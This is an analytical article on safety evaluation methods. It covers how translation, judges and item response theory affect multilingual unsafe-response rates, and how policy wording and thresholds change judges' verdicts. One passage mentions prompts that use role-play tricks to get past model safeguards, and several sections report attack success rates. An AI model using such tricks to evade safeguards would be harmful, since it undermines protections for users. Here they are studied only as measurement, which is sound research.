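Most multilingual safety benchmarks begin as prompts in one language, usually English, which people or software translate. Researchers send every version to the same models and compare how often the responses are unsafe. In *A Translational Note on AI Safety Evaluation* (2026), for example, 75 HarmBench prompts drew no unsafe responses in English. The same prompts in five other languages drew 35 unsafe responses out of 375, with rates from 6.7% in Tagalog to 10.7% in Swahili and Bengali.

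A gap like this may mean that the model is less safe outside English, but other things can also change the unsafe rate in one language:

| Source of the difference | Example | Effect on the unsafe rate |
|---|---|---|
| Weaker safety | the developer trained refusals mostly on English examples | raises it |
| A language that is harder overall | every model handles harmful requests in it less reliably | raises it |
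| A mistranslated prompt | "hot-wire a car" becomes "warm a car" | raises or lowers it |
| A concept that does not carry over | a Bengali prompt asks for an American's Social Security number | raises or lowers it |
| A judge that reads the language badly | the judge overlooks dangerous details in a Javanese reply | raises or lowers it |
| Incomprehension | the model replies off topic, and the judge counts the reply as safe | lowers it |

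Because some of these effects can cancel out, two languages with the same unsafe rate may still differ in safety.

### The multi-group model

Zhang and colleagues try to separate some of these sources with an extended version of the two-parameter model:

P(safe) = σ(α[(θ + δ) − (β + γ + τ)]).

The first bracket describes the model and the second describes the prompt:

| Term | Depends on | Meaning |
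|---|---|---|
| α | prompt | discrimination |
| θ | model | the model's overall ability, which here means safety |
| δ | model and language | how much safer the model is in this language than θ implies |
| β | prompt | the prompt's difficulty in English |
| γ | language | extra difficulty that all prompts share in this language |
| τ | prompt and language | extra difficulty of this prompt in this language, beyond γ |

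English is the reference language, so δ, γ and τ are zero for English and the formula becomes the ordinary two-parameter model. This choice makes θ in effect a model's ability in English, although Zhang and colleagues call it language-agnostic.

Suppose a prompt has α = 1.5 and β = −0.5, and a model has θ = 1. In English, the expression inside σ is 1.5 × (1 + 0.5) = 2.25, so the model responds safely 90% of the time. In Swahili, suppose the model is slightly weaker (δ = −0.2) and the language slightly harder (γ = 0.3). With a faithful translation, τ is 0 and the expression is 1.5 × (0.8 + 0.2) = 1.5, so the safe rate is 82%. If the translation makes the request sound innocent, τ might be 1, which makes the expression 1.5 × (0.8 − 0.8) = 0 and lowers the safe rate to 50%.

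The unsafe rate is 10% in English and 50% in Swahili, but correcting this one translation would lower the Swahili rate to 18%. Without that correction, a reader might conclude that the model is five times as dangerous in Swahili.

The responses alone cannot determine the three language terms, because the prediction depends only on δ − γ − τ. For Swahili, an analyst could subtract a constant from every prompt's τ and add it to γ, or add a constant to both γ and every model's δ, without changing any prediction.

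The 40 anchor prompts separate τ from the other two terms because their τ stays close to zero, so any shift they share must go into γ or δ. The other 275 prompts have a horseshoe prior, which allows a few very large shifts among many tiny ones. That prior suits a benchmark where most translations are sound and a few are badly wrong, but it would be less suitable if every prompt had shifted by a moderate amount.

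Anchors cannot separate γ from δ, because both terms affect every prompt. Separating them requires a further assumption, for example that δ averages zero across the models. In Zhang and colleagues' estimates, δ averaged −0.26 outside English, so it includes part of the average language effect. A reader would need to consider γ and δ together to judge how much less safe the models are in Swahili.

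The terms also do not match the six sources one for one. γ would rise if every developer neglected Swahili, but also if the judge was too strict with all Swahili replies. Mistranslations, unfamiliar concepts and misjudged replies to a particular prompt all go into τ. The terms can therefore show whether a difference lies in the language, the model or the prompt, but finding the cause requires other evidence.

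### English was often the least safe language

Zhang and colleagues tested their 61 configurations of 16 models on MultiJail in English, Chinese, Italian, Vietnamese, Arabic, Korean, Thai, Bengali, Swahili and Javanese. GPT-5.2 scored the 1.9 million responses.

Earlier studies mostly found that models are less safe in low-resource languages, which have little text for training them. Zhang and colleagues found the reverse for 22 of the 61 configurations, which gave more unsafe responses in English than in any other language. Both the raw rates and the fitted abilities show this, so the result does not depend on the choice of anchors. When the researchers used each of the other nine languages as the reference in turn, between 19 and 22 configurations showed the same pattern.

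The reversal was large in xAI's Grok models. Grok configurations without step-by-step reasoning responded unsafely 35.4% of the time in English and 18.8% in Bengali. For those with reasoning, the rates were 10.0% and 6.8%.

Versions of Grok made up 16 of the 61 configurations, so at least six of the 22 that were least safe in English came from other developers. When Zhang and colleagues counted each model only once, six of the 16 models were least safe in English. Only four of the 16 were versions of Grok, so at least two of those six came from other developers.

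Grok has a much greater influence on the average across all models, where English again had the highest unsafe rate. Grok's unsafe rate was 6.7 percentage points higher in English than in Javanese, which alone raises the English average by about 1.7 points relative to the Javanese one. No model from the other four developers had an overall unsafe rate above 11.8%. The average is therefore a poor guide to how those developers' models behave.

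Zhang and colleagues do not explain what causes the reversal. They suggest that developers may balance helpfulness and safety differently, which would fit the differences between model families, but they did not test this.

### Refusals that are really incomprehension

A simpler explanation would be that Grok looks safer in Javanese or Bengali because it fails to understand the request. Zhang and colleagues checked this by having GPT-4.1-mini look for replies that showed a failure to understand the language. They then removed those replies, along with blocked requests, and recalculated the unsafe rates from 50,400 Grok responses in each of four languages:

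| Language | Replies classed as incomprehension | Unsafe rate before | Unsafe rate after |
|---|---|---|---|
| English | 288 (0.6%) | 22.0% | 22.3% |
| Bengali | 330 (0.7%) | 12.3% | 12.5% |
| Swahili | 907 (1.8%) | 14.7% | 15.0% |
| Javanese | 2,040 (4.0%) | 15.4% | 16.1% |

Grok presumably understands English, so most of the 288 English cases are probably the classifier's mistakes. Incomprehension was more common in Javanese, but removing such cases raised the Javanese unsafe rate by less than one point, and the English rate was still much higher. This rules out plain incomprehension as the main cause of Grok's reversal. The check would not detect a model that understands a Javanese request but lacks the vocabulary to give useful instructions.

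Incomprehension is a bigger problem for weaker models. *XL-SafetyBench* (Choi, Kim and colleagues, 2026) tested ten leading models and 27 models built for particular countries, and counted irrelevant or incoherent replies separately from refusals. The leading models almost never gave such replies. Among the local models, those with lower attack success rates tended to give more of these replies (r = −0.81). Part of this correlation is built in, because a reply cannot be both harmful and irrelevant. However, of the seven local models with attack success rates below 35%, four gave more irrelevant or incoherent replies than proper refusals. The French-English model CroissantLLM had an attack success rate of only 8.0% but scored close to chance on a multilingual knowledge test.

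The copyright prompts in *A Translational Note on AI Safety Evaluation* had the same problem. They measured capability instead of safety, and the unsafe rates quoted earlier from that study exclude them.

Testers can avoid rewarding a model for failing to understand a prompt by requiring responses to be relevant as well as safe. Government AI institutes from several countries did this in a joint exercise that Vij, Chua and colleagues (2026) describe in *Improving Methodologies for LLM Evaluations Across Global Languages*. They tested two open-weight models in ten languages and had people check the responses. Acceptable responses were slightly less common outside English, generally within about 10 to 15% of the English results. Gibberish and invented content were more common in Farsi, Telugu and Swahili. A relevance rule stops gibberish from earning a point, but the score then measures language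 skill along with safety, so a lower score in Telugu could mean that the model is less safe in Telugu or that it is worse at the language.

Dropping invalid replies is also risky, because models may leave different items unanswered in different languages. Shao, Tao and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Behavioural Signatures of Large Language Models through Psychometric Profiling*, gave nine models psychological questionnaires in English and Chinese. The models gave no usable answer to 17.2% of the items in English and 9.5% in Chinese, and all nine had more missing answers in English. If a safety benchmark had missing answers in a similar pattern, dropping those items would mean comparing the two languages on different sets of items.

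### Prompts that change in translation

In Zhang and colleagues' results, the median absolute τ was about 0.46, but the largest was 8.56. These shifts were mostly specific to individual prompts, since language and type of harm together explained only 8.2% of their variance. τ was larger than the language's overall shift for 44% of non-anchor prompts in Javanese and 34% in Swahili, compared with 17–27% in the other languages.

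Among the 100 prompt-language pairs with the highest τ, physical harms had higher averages than more abstract ones. Theft averaged 4.02 and weapons 2.70, compared with 2.17 for discrimination. But theft's average is high because of a single prompt, which asks how to hot-wire a car without setting off the alarm and had a τ between 5.03 and 8.56 in seven languages. The other 11 theft pairs average about 2.1, roughly the same as discrimination. Child abuse ranked second with an average of 3.90, but it had only two pairs, and one was a mistranslation. The weapons average is better evidence for the pattern because it comes from 16 pairs.

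The car prompt was mistranslated, at least in Bengali, where it asks how to warm up a car. Another Bengali prompt asks which medicines would be most profitable to sell to children, where the English says "drugs". In Chinese, a prompt about drugging someone's drink became a question about secretly drinking it. All three translations made the request milder, so some of the extra "unsafe" responses may have been reasonable answers to a different question.

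One speaker of each language rated the 945 translations into Chinese, Thai and Bengali. They rated 40 as poor or unintelligible and found noticeable problems in another 66, for a total of 11%. The poor and unintelligible translations had an average τ of 0.58, compared with 0.13 for good ones. Six of the 50 most extreme values of τ came from severe mistranslations, when about two would be expected by chance.

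Across the whole benchmark, however, poor translation does not appear to be the main reason why τ varies. Automatic translation-quality scores had a correlation of about −0.10 with τ, so they explained only about 1% of its variance. For the native speakers' ratings, the correlation was −0.01. Individual errors can still do damage without showing up in these figures, because a few badly translated prompts barely change a rank correlation over thousands. The 1% may also be an underestimate, because the automatic scores are unreliable. Their average correlation with the native speakers' ratings was 0.29 in Bengali and only 0.09 in Chinese.

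Some prompts had a high τ despite a perfect translation. The native speakers examined 30 of these and found a cultural or conceptual mismatch in 12. One Bengali prompt came from someone wanted by the FBI who was looking for a country without an extradition agreement with the United States. In five of the 12, the speakers also felt that the request had become less threatening, become less specific, or changed in formality in their culture. Judging whether 12 out of 30 is high would require the same check on well-translated prompts with a low τ. Zhang and colleagues treat cultural mismatch only as a plausible contributor.

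Judges that misread replies could also inflate τ. *Challenges and Recommendations for LLM-as-a-Judge in Multilingual Settings and for Low-Resource Languages* (2026), a survey of 33 papers, lists overestimating performance in low-resource languages as a common problem with judges. Vij and colleagues report that responses in French, Korean, Japanese and Farsi tend to avoid direct rejection, so a judge that looks for a blunt "I cannot" could misclassify them.

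Zhang and colleagues compared GPT-5.2's judgments with those of two human evaluators on 30 responses per language. After correcting for chance, agreement was perfect in Arabic, Korean and Swahili but between 0.73 and 0.74 in Bengali, Chinese and Javanese. When they compared GPT-5.2 with two other AI judges, disagreement was more common for the 100 prompt-language pairs with the largest shifts in either direction (17.7%) than for the rest (9.8%). Across all pairs, however, disagreement correlated only weakly with the size of the shift (0.10). Misjudged responses may therefore explain some extreme values of τ but not most of its variation.

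### Whether the reversal appears elsewhere

Zhang and colleagues found the English reversal again on XSafety. This second result matters because the MultiJail prompts originated in English and might simply work better in their original wording. Zhang and colleagues describe XSafety as another set of English prompts, translated with Google Translate. *All Languages Matter* (2023), the paper that introduced XSafety, instead reports that its team took most of the prompts from an earlier benchmark, removed sentences tied to Chinese culture, and hired professional translators. If many of the prompts began in Chinese, the English versions would themselves be translations, and the replication would be stronger evidence than Zhang and colleagues claim.

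Other studies find gaps in both directions. Neuwinger, Yukhymenko and Schlag (2026), in *How I Aligned Your Model*, built a set of prompts called MSafeTemp by turning harmful English requests into templates, translating them, and filling the gaps with new details. They used requests from HarmBench in 60 languages and from WildGuardMix, another collection of harmful prompts, in 44. The percentages of unsafe responses for five of their models were:

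| Model | HarmBench, English | HarmBench, translated | WildGuardMix, English | WildGuardMix, translated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.3-70B | 13.0 | 5.3 | 6.7 | 5.6 |
| Gemma-4-31B | 6.5 | 4.2 | 0.8 | 3.2 |
| Qwen3.5-27B | 0.5 | 0.4 | 0.0 | 0.3 |
| Apertus-70B | 8.5 | 13.0 | 3.2 | 14.2 |
| Olmo-3.1-32B | 0.0 | 13.7 | 2.8 | 10.7 |

Llama-3.3-70B was less safe in English on both sets, so Grok is not the only model that shows a reversal. Gemma's gap changed direction between the two sets, which suggests that the choice of prompts matters as well as the model. The comparison does not isolate the effect of language, because the translated requests also contain wording and details that are not in the English originals.

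*AIR-BENCH Live* (2026) reports smaller gaps. It compares the safety scores of 14 models on 670 English prompts with their scores on the full set of 2,680 prompts, which covers English and three other languages. Two models had perfect scores on both. The other 12 scored 0.03 lower on the full set on average, though three of them scored slightly higher. These figures understate the gaps between English and the other languages because a quarter of the full set is in English. Gemini 2.5 Flash, for example, scored 0.65 in English and 0.53 overall, which implies about 0.49 in the other three languages.

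Newer versions of Grok do not show the reversal in these other tests. Grok 4.3 scored 0.72 on both sets of prompts in *AIR-BENCH Live*. In Choi and colleagues' tests, attacks on Grok-4.20 succeeded 3.1% of the time with American prompts in English and between 21.1% and 48.2% of the time with prompts for nine other countries in those countries' languages. These results do not contradict Zhang and colleagues', because both the model versions and the prompts differ. They show that a gap measured on one version of a model with one set of prompts is weak evidence about the next version or other prompts.

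A reversal can also arise when an attack works less well after translation. *ROK-FORTRESS* (Lee, Maurya and colleagues, 2026) tested requests related to national security and public safety in English and Korean. Many of the prompts used tricks such as role play to get past a model's safeguards. Responses to the Korean versions were consistently less harmful. When the same requests were made without the tricks, closed models were still slightly safer in Korean, but open models were less safe in Korean than in English. Models therefore appeared safer in Korean partly because the tricks worked better in English. This explanation may apply less to MultiJail, where many of the prompts are plain questions.

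### How much of an item carries over

Despite these shifts, a prompt's difficulty in one language helps predict its difficulty in others. Zhang and colleagues hid all the responses in one language, fitted their IRT model to the other nine, and predicted the hidden responses. The IRT model ranked a safe response above an unsafe one 87.5% of the time, compared with 70.1% for a prediction based only on each AI model's average. Including τ made no difference, because estimating how a prompt's difficulty shifts in a language requires responses in that language. When the researchers hid responses at random instead, including τ raised the figure from 88.7% to 93.9%. Most of what makes a prompt difficult thus seems to carry over between languages, while a smaller part seems specific to each language. None of the simple alternatives they tested used a prompt's average across the other nine languages,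 so the advantage of IRT here is uncertain.

Tests of mathematics and general knowledge allow a closer look at individual items. *Does Item Response Theory Generalize Across Languages?*, a study from the University of Copenhagen, used 250 mathematics problems in 11 languages from the MGSM benchmark and 400 multiple-choice questions in seven languages from Global MMLU. The researchers ran about 100 language models on each test, all with fewer than 20 billion parameters. They then fitted IRT models separately in each language and compared the estimates.

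Difficulty carried over between languages much better than discrimination. Under the two-parameter model, the rank correlation between two languages averaged 0.48 for difficulty on the mathematics problems and 0.47 on the knowledge questions. For discrimination, it was about 0.10 on both. Noise in the estimates does not fully explain the low correlation for discrimination, because the estimates correlated at 0.61 when the researchers split the models into two halves and fitted the mathematics problems in the same language once on each half.

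To test for differential item functioning (DIF), the researchers used as anchors the quarter of items whose difficulty rank varied least across languages. They then compared the difficulty of the remaining items with English:

| | Mathematics (MGSM) | Knowledge (Global MMLU) |
|---|---|---|
| Tested items with significant DIF, average | 48.3% | 31.8% |
| Range across languages | 34–63% | 21–69% |
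| Average shift in difficulty, ignoring direction | 1.14 | 1.50 |

A shift of this size changes a model's chance of answering correctly by about 22 percentage points on average, if that chance would otherwise be 50%. Swahili raises the average for the knowledge questions considerably, with a DIF rate of 69% compared with 21% to 27% for the other five languages.

The percentages exclude the anchors, which are the most stable items by design. If none of the anchors has DIF, the shares for the full tests are about 36% and 24%. But an item can keep its rank and still work differently across languages, because ranks don't change when translation makes every item harder by the same amount.

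In Global MMLU, 45.1% of the science, technology and mathematics questions showed DIF, the highest rate of any subject, compared with 23.5% in the humanities. These results conflict with the paper's recommendation to treat science and mathematics questions as more stable across languages, which is based on their difficulty ranks agreeing better. Test-makers should therefore not assume that technical questions are safe to translate without checking.

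These results are a good reason to expect that some safety benchmark items will shift when translated, but they cannot show how many or in which direction. A model that misunderstands a mathematics problem usually gets it wrong, but a model that misunderstands a harmful request may get credit for a safe response. The right response to a question about drugs or political speech may also depend on local law and custom, unlike the answer to a sum. And the models in these tests were fairly small, so their weak Swahili may have produced shifts that leading models would not show.

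### Prompts written in the language itself

Some benchmarks avoid translation, and others use it for only some of their prompts. *LLM Safety Alignment in Low-Resource Languages* (2026) describes PolygloToxicityPrompts, which has 425,000 naturally occurring prompts in 17 languages, and LinguaSafe, which combines translated, adapted and natively written prompts in 12. The prompts in Choi and colleagues' benchmark concern local institutions and platforms. One Korean prompt asks for help with a fraud based on *jeonse*, a system in which tenants pay a large deposit instead of rent. Language models drafted the prompts, and two native speakers for each country chose among the drafts.

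Native prompts can reveal harms that a translated benchmark would miss, but they make scores harder to compare. Choi and colleagues' attacks on the ten leading models succeeded 34.5% of the time with American prompts and 57.0% with prompts for the United Arab Emirates. The models may be less safe in Arabic, or the Arabic prompts may be more effective attacks. Each country has its own prompts, so there are no common items to serve as anchors for separating these explanations. Each country also has only one language in the benchmark, so Choi and colleagues could not separate the effect of language from that of country.

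Lee and colleagues separated the effect of language from that of cultural setting by producing four versions of 670 prompts. Each prompt appeared in English and in Korean, and in each language it appeared once with American institutions and places and once with South Korean ones. Professional translators chose replacements that kept the harmful purpose the same. The Korean language made most models more cautious, but the effect of the Korean setting differed between models, and in some it offset part of the extra caution. A study that translated the prompts without changing the setting would have missed the setting's effect.

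Neuwinger and colleagues made a similar comparison in many more languages. They replaced generic details in a translated template with a local group, institution or event, and kept the rest of the wording fixed. The local and generic versions drew unsafe responses about equally often, but of the harmful requests that succeeded in at least one version, fewer than half succeeded in both. Similar averages can therefore hide large differences between items. These differences may not all be due to local culture, because swapping one generic detail for another also often changed whether the model complied.

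## Do safety scores stay comparable when the written policy changes?

Translating a benchmark changes its prompts, but a new policy can change the scores even when every prompt and response stays the same, because the policy defines which responses count as unsafe. Companies often revise their rules, and two testers may word the same rules differently.

| Change to the policy | Example | What should happen to the verdicts |
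|---|---|---|
| Same rules, new wording | "must not share" becomes "is prohibited from sharing" | all stay the same |
| Same categories, new threshold | "any violation" becomes "clear and significant violations" | those near the boundary change, in one direction |
| Different coverage | the new rules allow sexual images but forbid insults to religion | some change in each direction |

If only the policy's wording has changed, any changed verdict is an error. After the other two kinds of change, some verdicts should change, and a judge that kept them all would not be following its instructions.

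### Whether the judge or the model reads the policy

A tester can give the policy to the judge, to the model under test, or to both. If both read it, separating the change in scoring from the change in the model's behaviour takes four scores. Suppose a company adopts a stricter policy and gets these safety scores:

| | Judge applies the old policy | Judge applies the new policy |
|---|---|---|
| Model follows the old policy | 90% | 70% |
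| Model follows the new policy | 94% | 88% |

The stricter scoring lowered the model's score by 20 points, and its better behaviour raised it by 18. If the company publishes only the first and last scores, 90% and 88%, the model will seem to have become slightly less safe.

Research on policy changes has mostly studied the judge. *CourtGuard* (Suleymanov, Bayramov and colleagues, 2026) describes a judge that retrieves passages from whatever policy documents the user supplies and has two AI agents argue about whether a response violates them. When the researchers replaced its safety policy with Wikipedia's rules on vandalism, the judge classified 90 of 100 edits correctly without retraining.

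Another test added OpenAI's usage policies to a safety policy from the industry group MLCommons. With one of the two underlying models, accuracy on the JailJudge benchmark rose from 84.0% to 88.7%. But the benchmark's labels stayed the same when the policy changed, so the rise shows only that the judge's verdicts matched those labels more often under the combined policy. Testing whether a judge follows a policy requires labels that change with the policy.

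### The same policy in other words

*Are LLM Safety Judges Policy-Invariant?* (Weng, Feng and Xie, 2026) tested what happens when only the policy's wording changes. The test used 500 recordings of AI agents at work, 300 from the benchmark ASSEBench and 200 from another benchmark, R-Judge. A judge read each recording together with a policy of six rules, such as a ban on sharing user data without authorization, and labeled it SAFE or UNSAFE. The four main judges were small, cheap models of the kind companies use for automated checks. GPT-5.4-mini judged all 500 recordings, and the others judged 200 to 300.

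Weng and colleagues had a language model reword the policy by changing the sentence structure, replacing words with synonyms, or moving exceptions from inside a rule to the front. Three people then compared each version with the original on six points, including the force of each rule, its exceptions and the default verdict in cases of doubt. The researchers used a version only if all three people agreed that none of the six points had changed. On the first attempt, 97% of the versions passed, and the researchers regenerated the rest until they passed.

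Judges also contradict themselves when nothing changes. Weng and colleagues therefore ran the original prompt three times at temperature zero, measured how often two runs disagreed, and subtracted that rate. GPT-5.4-mini, for example, changed about 7.9% of its verdicts after rewording but 6.8% on a simple rerun, which leaves an excess of 1.1%. They later added a larger judge, GPT-5.6-sol. The table gives the disagreement between reruns, then the excess for each kind of rewording:

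| Judge | Reruns | Sentence structure | Synonyms | Moved exceptions | All three |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4-mini | 6.8% | 1.3% | −0.6% | 2.7% | 1.1% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 0.7% | 3.5% | 1.1% | 6.4% | 3.6% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 5.0% | 1.2% | 0.6% | 9.1% | 3.5% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 1.1% | 10.4% | 5.8% | 6.6% | 7.6% |
| GPT-5.6-sol | 6.3% | 0.0% | −1.5% | −0.8% | −0.8% |

The combined excess was statistically significant for Claude, DeepSeek and Gemini. In one case, human labellers judged an agent's republishing of a copyrighted public-health text safe under both a strict and a lenient standard. DeepSeek also rated it safe in all three reruns and after the change in sentence structure, but rated the same recording unsafe after the synonym changes or the moved exceptions, citing the copyright notice.

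Some of these figures are more dependable than others. Gemini's 10.4% fell to 2.1% when the researchers collected new verdicts, possibly because Google had changed the model in the meantime. DeepSeek's excess on moved exceptions persisted, at 9.5% in the new collection, 7.2% under a second policy with a different structure, and 4.1% on a third benchmark. GPT-5.4-mini was the steadiest of the four small judges under the first policy but the least steady under the second (6.1%), while Claude's excess fell to 0.5%. A tester therefore needs to check the judge with the policy that the benchmark uses.

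The paper's synonyms are debatable. In one example, "private information" becomes "confidential data" and "authorization" becomes "consent", and a lawyer might not treat these as equivalent.

The correction for reruns may also be slightly too large. Weng and colleagues treat the majority verdict of the three reruns as the judge's normal answer, but they estimate random variation from how often two single runs disagree. If a judge calls a recording unsafe 90% of the time, two single runs disagree 18% of the time, while a single run disagrees with the majority of three only 12% of the time. Subtracting the larger number would hide a small effect of wording in judges that vary a lot between runs. This may be why GPT-5.4-mini's excess on R-Judge was −2.9%, with a confidence interval entirely below zero. GPT-5.6-sol also varies a lot, so its result rules out a large effect of wording but perhaps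 not an effect of one or two points.

### Stricter and looser thresholds

Weng and colleagues also wrote strict and lenient versions of the policy with the same six categories. Under the strict version, sharing user data is unsafe unless the user authorized the exact recipient, and the judge should answer UNSAFE when in doubt. Under the lenient version, sharing is unsafe only if the user clearly did not authorize it or it causes significant harm, and the judge should lean towards SAFE.

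Weng and colleagues tested each judge on 200 ASSEBench recordings. Each recording comes with two human labels, one by a strict standard and one by a lenient standard. They call a recording clear if the two labels agree and ambiguous if they differ.

| Judge | Verdicts changed by the switch | Clear recordings | Ambiguous recordings |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4-mini | 61.5% | 58.7% | 70.0% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 32.0% | 31.3% | 34.0% |
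| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 70.5% | 68.0% | 78.0% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 35.0% | 30.0% | 50.0% |
| GPT-5.6-sol | 59.0% | not reported | not reported |

Of the 516 verdicts that changed, 515 went from UNSAFE to SAFE, as they should. This is good evidence that the judges' verdicts depend on the policy. But the share of recordings DeepSeek labels unsafe would fall by 70.5 percentage points without any agent behaving differently.

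In the paper's own results, the threshold switch changed far more verdicts than rewording did, which contradicts its central claim that judges react to real rule changes and mere rewording with "comparable strength". After subtracting the disagreement between reruns from both figures, the threshold switch changed about 4.5 times as many verdicts as rewording for Gemini, about 9 times as many for Claude, 19 times for DeepSeek and 50 times for GPT-5.4-mini. Rewording produced no excess over reruns for GPT-5.6-sol. The two effects are close only if every malformed reply from Gemini counts as a changed verdict, which raises Gemini's excess from rewording from 7.6% to 26.6%. A malformed reply is a real fault in a judge, but it isn't a changed safety verdict.

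A weaker version of the claim has some support. The researchers also made slight changes of meaning, such as replacing "must not" with "should avoid", or describing safe conduct before unsafe conduct. Excess changes ranged from −2.5% to 9.7%, about the same as for pure rewording. But the annotators thought 30% of these versions had not changed the meaning, so we would expect a small effect.

The four small judges changed 30% to 68% of their verdicts on clear recordings, which people labelled the same by either standard. In ASSEBench as a whole, the two human labels differ for only about 10% of recordings. The comparison is imperfect because ASSEBench's labellers did not use Weng and colleagues' two policies, but the judges' verdicts seem to change far more than people's labels do when a policy becomes more lenient. For comparisons of scores across policy versions, this excess change is a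 bigger problem than the few percent of verdicts that depend on wording.

### Clear cases and the summary score

Weng and colleagues call a changed verdict "unreasonable" if the recording is clear and the rewording preserved the policy's meaning. Of all the verdicts that changed across the five kinds of rewrite, 18% to 43% were unreasonable for the small judges and 31% for GPT-5.6-sol. They treat the 31% as a failure of policy invariance that remains even in a larger model.

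This share includes changes that a rerun alone would have produced. In the samples of 200, about two-thirds of the recordings with ambiguity labels were clear, and three of the five kinds of rewrite preserved the meaning. If verdicts changed at random, 40% of the changes (2/3 × 3/5) would therefore count as unreasonable. GPT-5.6-sol's share was below that, at 31%, and rewording changed no more of its verdicts than rerunning did. This judge is sometimes inconsistent on clear cases, but there is no evidence here that the wording is the cause. GPT-5.4-mini's share was lower, at 18%, partly because its sample had equal numbers of clear and ambiguous recordings, so random changes would give it 30% rather than 40%.

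The excess on clear recordings alone is better evidence. It was 2.7% for GPT-5.4-mini, 3.3% for Claude, 3.7% for DeepSeek and 6.5% for Gemini, all statistically significant. For the first three, the excess on ambiguous recordings was similar, between 3.3% and 4.0%, so rewording affected clear recordings about as often as ambiguous ones.

The paper combines its results in a Policy Invariance Score:

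PIS = max(0, 1 − 5 × [0.4E + 0.3(1 − R) + 0.3U]).

E is the excess after rewording, with negative values counted as 0. R is the share of threshold changes in the expected direction, and U is the "unreasonable" share. For GPT-5.6-sol, E is 0 and R is 1, so only U, at 0.31, lowers the score. The score is 1 − 5 × 0.093, or about 0.54, which the paper labels "fragile".

E (the excess) has the largest weight but little effect on the score, because it is only a few percent, while U (the "unreasonable" share) is often 30% or more. DeepSeek loses 0.07 points for E and about 0.65 for U. When the researchers collected new verdicts, DeepSeek's E rose slightly, from 3.5% to 4.0%, but its U fell from 43% to 29%. Its score rose from 0.28 to 0.48 and its label improved from "unreliable" to "fragile", although it was no less sensitive to wording. R rewards changes in the right direction even when they are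 excessive, so the score does not penalize the overreaction on clear recordings.

The multiplier of 5 is also arbitrary. Weng and colleagues chose it so that the worst result would be near zero. With a multiplier of 1, every judge would score above 0.8 and be labelled "robust". Weng and colleagues acknowledge that the weights reflect their own priorities. They also tried 2,000 random sets of weights, and GPT-5.4-mini almost always ranked first among the small judges, but this check did not vary the definition of U. The separate components are more useful than the score.

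### Policies that cover different things

Whether an image is labelled unsafe can depend on the policy. *Towards Policy-Adaptive Image Guardrail* (Piao, Yan and colleagues, 2026) introduces SafeEditBench, a benchmark built from 62 pairs of images. One image in each pair contains something harmful, and the other is a copy in which editing software replaced the harmful part, for instance by turning a weapon into a camera. People labelled the same images under five policies, and the share labelled unsafe ranged from 0% under the most permissive policy (L1) to 59% under the strictest (L5).

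The policies differ in subject as well as strictness, although the paper describes them as levels of strictness. L5 forbids any picture of a kiss, and L4 forbids images that glorify sadness. L2 allows sexually suggestive images but bans gratuitous gore and the disclosure of private information. Google's Gemini wrote all five, and some are deliberately strange, so the range from 0% to 59% probably exaggerates the differences between real companies' policies.

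Image detectors' scores changed with the labels. Llama Guard scored 100 under L1, which allows every image, and 0 under L5, while GLM-4V-9B scored 0 under L1 and 73 under L5. The L1 score is accuracy. The others are F1 scores, which combine the share of flagged images that are unsafe with the share of unsafe images that are flagged. GLM-4V-9B's score of 0 under L1 means that it flagged every image. Under L5, 59% of the images are unsafe, so a detector that flagged every image would get an F1 of 2 × 0.59 / 1.59, or 74. GLM-4V-9B's score of 73 is therefore no evidence that it applied the policy.

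*PolicyShiftGuard* (Song, Xu and colleagues, 2026) introduces a benchmark designed to detect this behaviour. It has 265 images and 28 policies for settings such as medical education, journalism and family services. Three AI models recorded facts about each image, such as whether it shows nudity or a medical setting, and the researchers kept the majority answer. Fixed rules then turned those facts into a verdict for each policy, so an image's label can change between policies only because the rules treat the same facts differently. Of the 265 images, 262 are acceptable under some of the policies they appear with and unacceptable under others, but the researchers chose images near policy boundaries, so the share would be lower for ordinary images.

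Song and colleagues' main measure uses pairs of tests that show the same image under two policies requiring opposite verdicts. A detector gets credit only if it is right both times. Random guessing would score 25%, and a detector that never changed its verdict would score zero. GuardReasoner-VL-3B had a respectable F1 of 59.2 but scored only 3.2% on the pairs. Gemini 3 Flash, the best existing model, scored 50.6%, and a model they trained for the task scored 72.1%. Many image detectors thus react too little to a new policy, whereas Weng and colleagues' judges appear to react too much to a new threshold. In both cases, good accuracy under one policy is weak evidence of accuracy under another.

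### One dataset under an old and a new policy

Pinterest has a procedure for measuring how much a policy revision changes content labels. *Decision Quality Evaluation Framework at Pinterest* (Tian, Paine and colleagues, 2026) describes a reference set of content that specialists label by hand, and demonstrates it on adult content. When the company updates its policy, the specialists relabel the set under the new rules. The company can then count how many items moved from acceptable to unacceptable and how many moved the other way. It does this before changing any of its moderation systems.

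Pinterest then evaluates its human moderators and language models against the new labels only. This shows whether they follow the current rules, but the scores can't be compared with those from before the revision. If a model's accuracy was 85% last year and is 80% now, the company needs to score last year's decisions against the new labels as well to tell whether the model got worse.

Some labels would probably change on relabelling even if the policy had not, because the specialists are not perfectly consistent. Weng and colleagues' judges likewise changed some verdicts on reruns. Having the specialists relabel a sample under the old policy would show how many labels change for this reason.

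### Policy versions in item response theory

IRT can describe these changes with the same kind of terms that separated languages:

P(safe) = σ(a(θ − b − γ − τ)).

Here b is an item's difficulty under the old policy, γ is a shift that the new policy applies to every item, and τ is an extra shift for one item. Both shifts are zero under the old policy. Fixing a = 1 and leaving out τ gives a version of the many-facet Rasch model, which *Evaluating LLM-as-a-Judge Beyond Score Alignment* (2026) describes as the Rasch model with added factors that may influence scores. *Rating the Raters* (2026) uses the many-facet model to place comments, survey questions and raters on a single scale, and a policy could be added as another factor.

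Suppose a benchmark has three items with difficulties of −1, 0 and 1, all with a discrimination of 1. The expected scores of two models would be:

| | Old policy | New policy: every item 1 unit harder | New policy: only the hardest item changes, by 3 units |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model X (θ = 1) | 70% | 50% | 55% |
| Model Y (θ = 0) | 50% | 30% | 42% |

In the second column, X scores 50%, the same as Y scored under the old policy, although X is one unit safer. An analyst who knows that every item became one unit harder can correct for the change and recover both abilities.

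In the third column, the average shift is again one unit, but it comes entirely from one item. An analyst who subtracted one unit from every item would estimate X's ability at 1.25 and Y's at 0.6, shrinking the gap between them from 1 to 0.65. This is differential item functioning (DIF), with the policies as the groups being compared, and correcting it requires a separate estimate for each item that moved.

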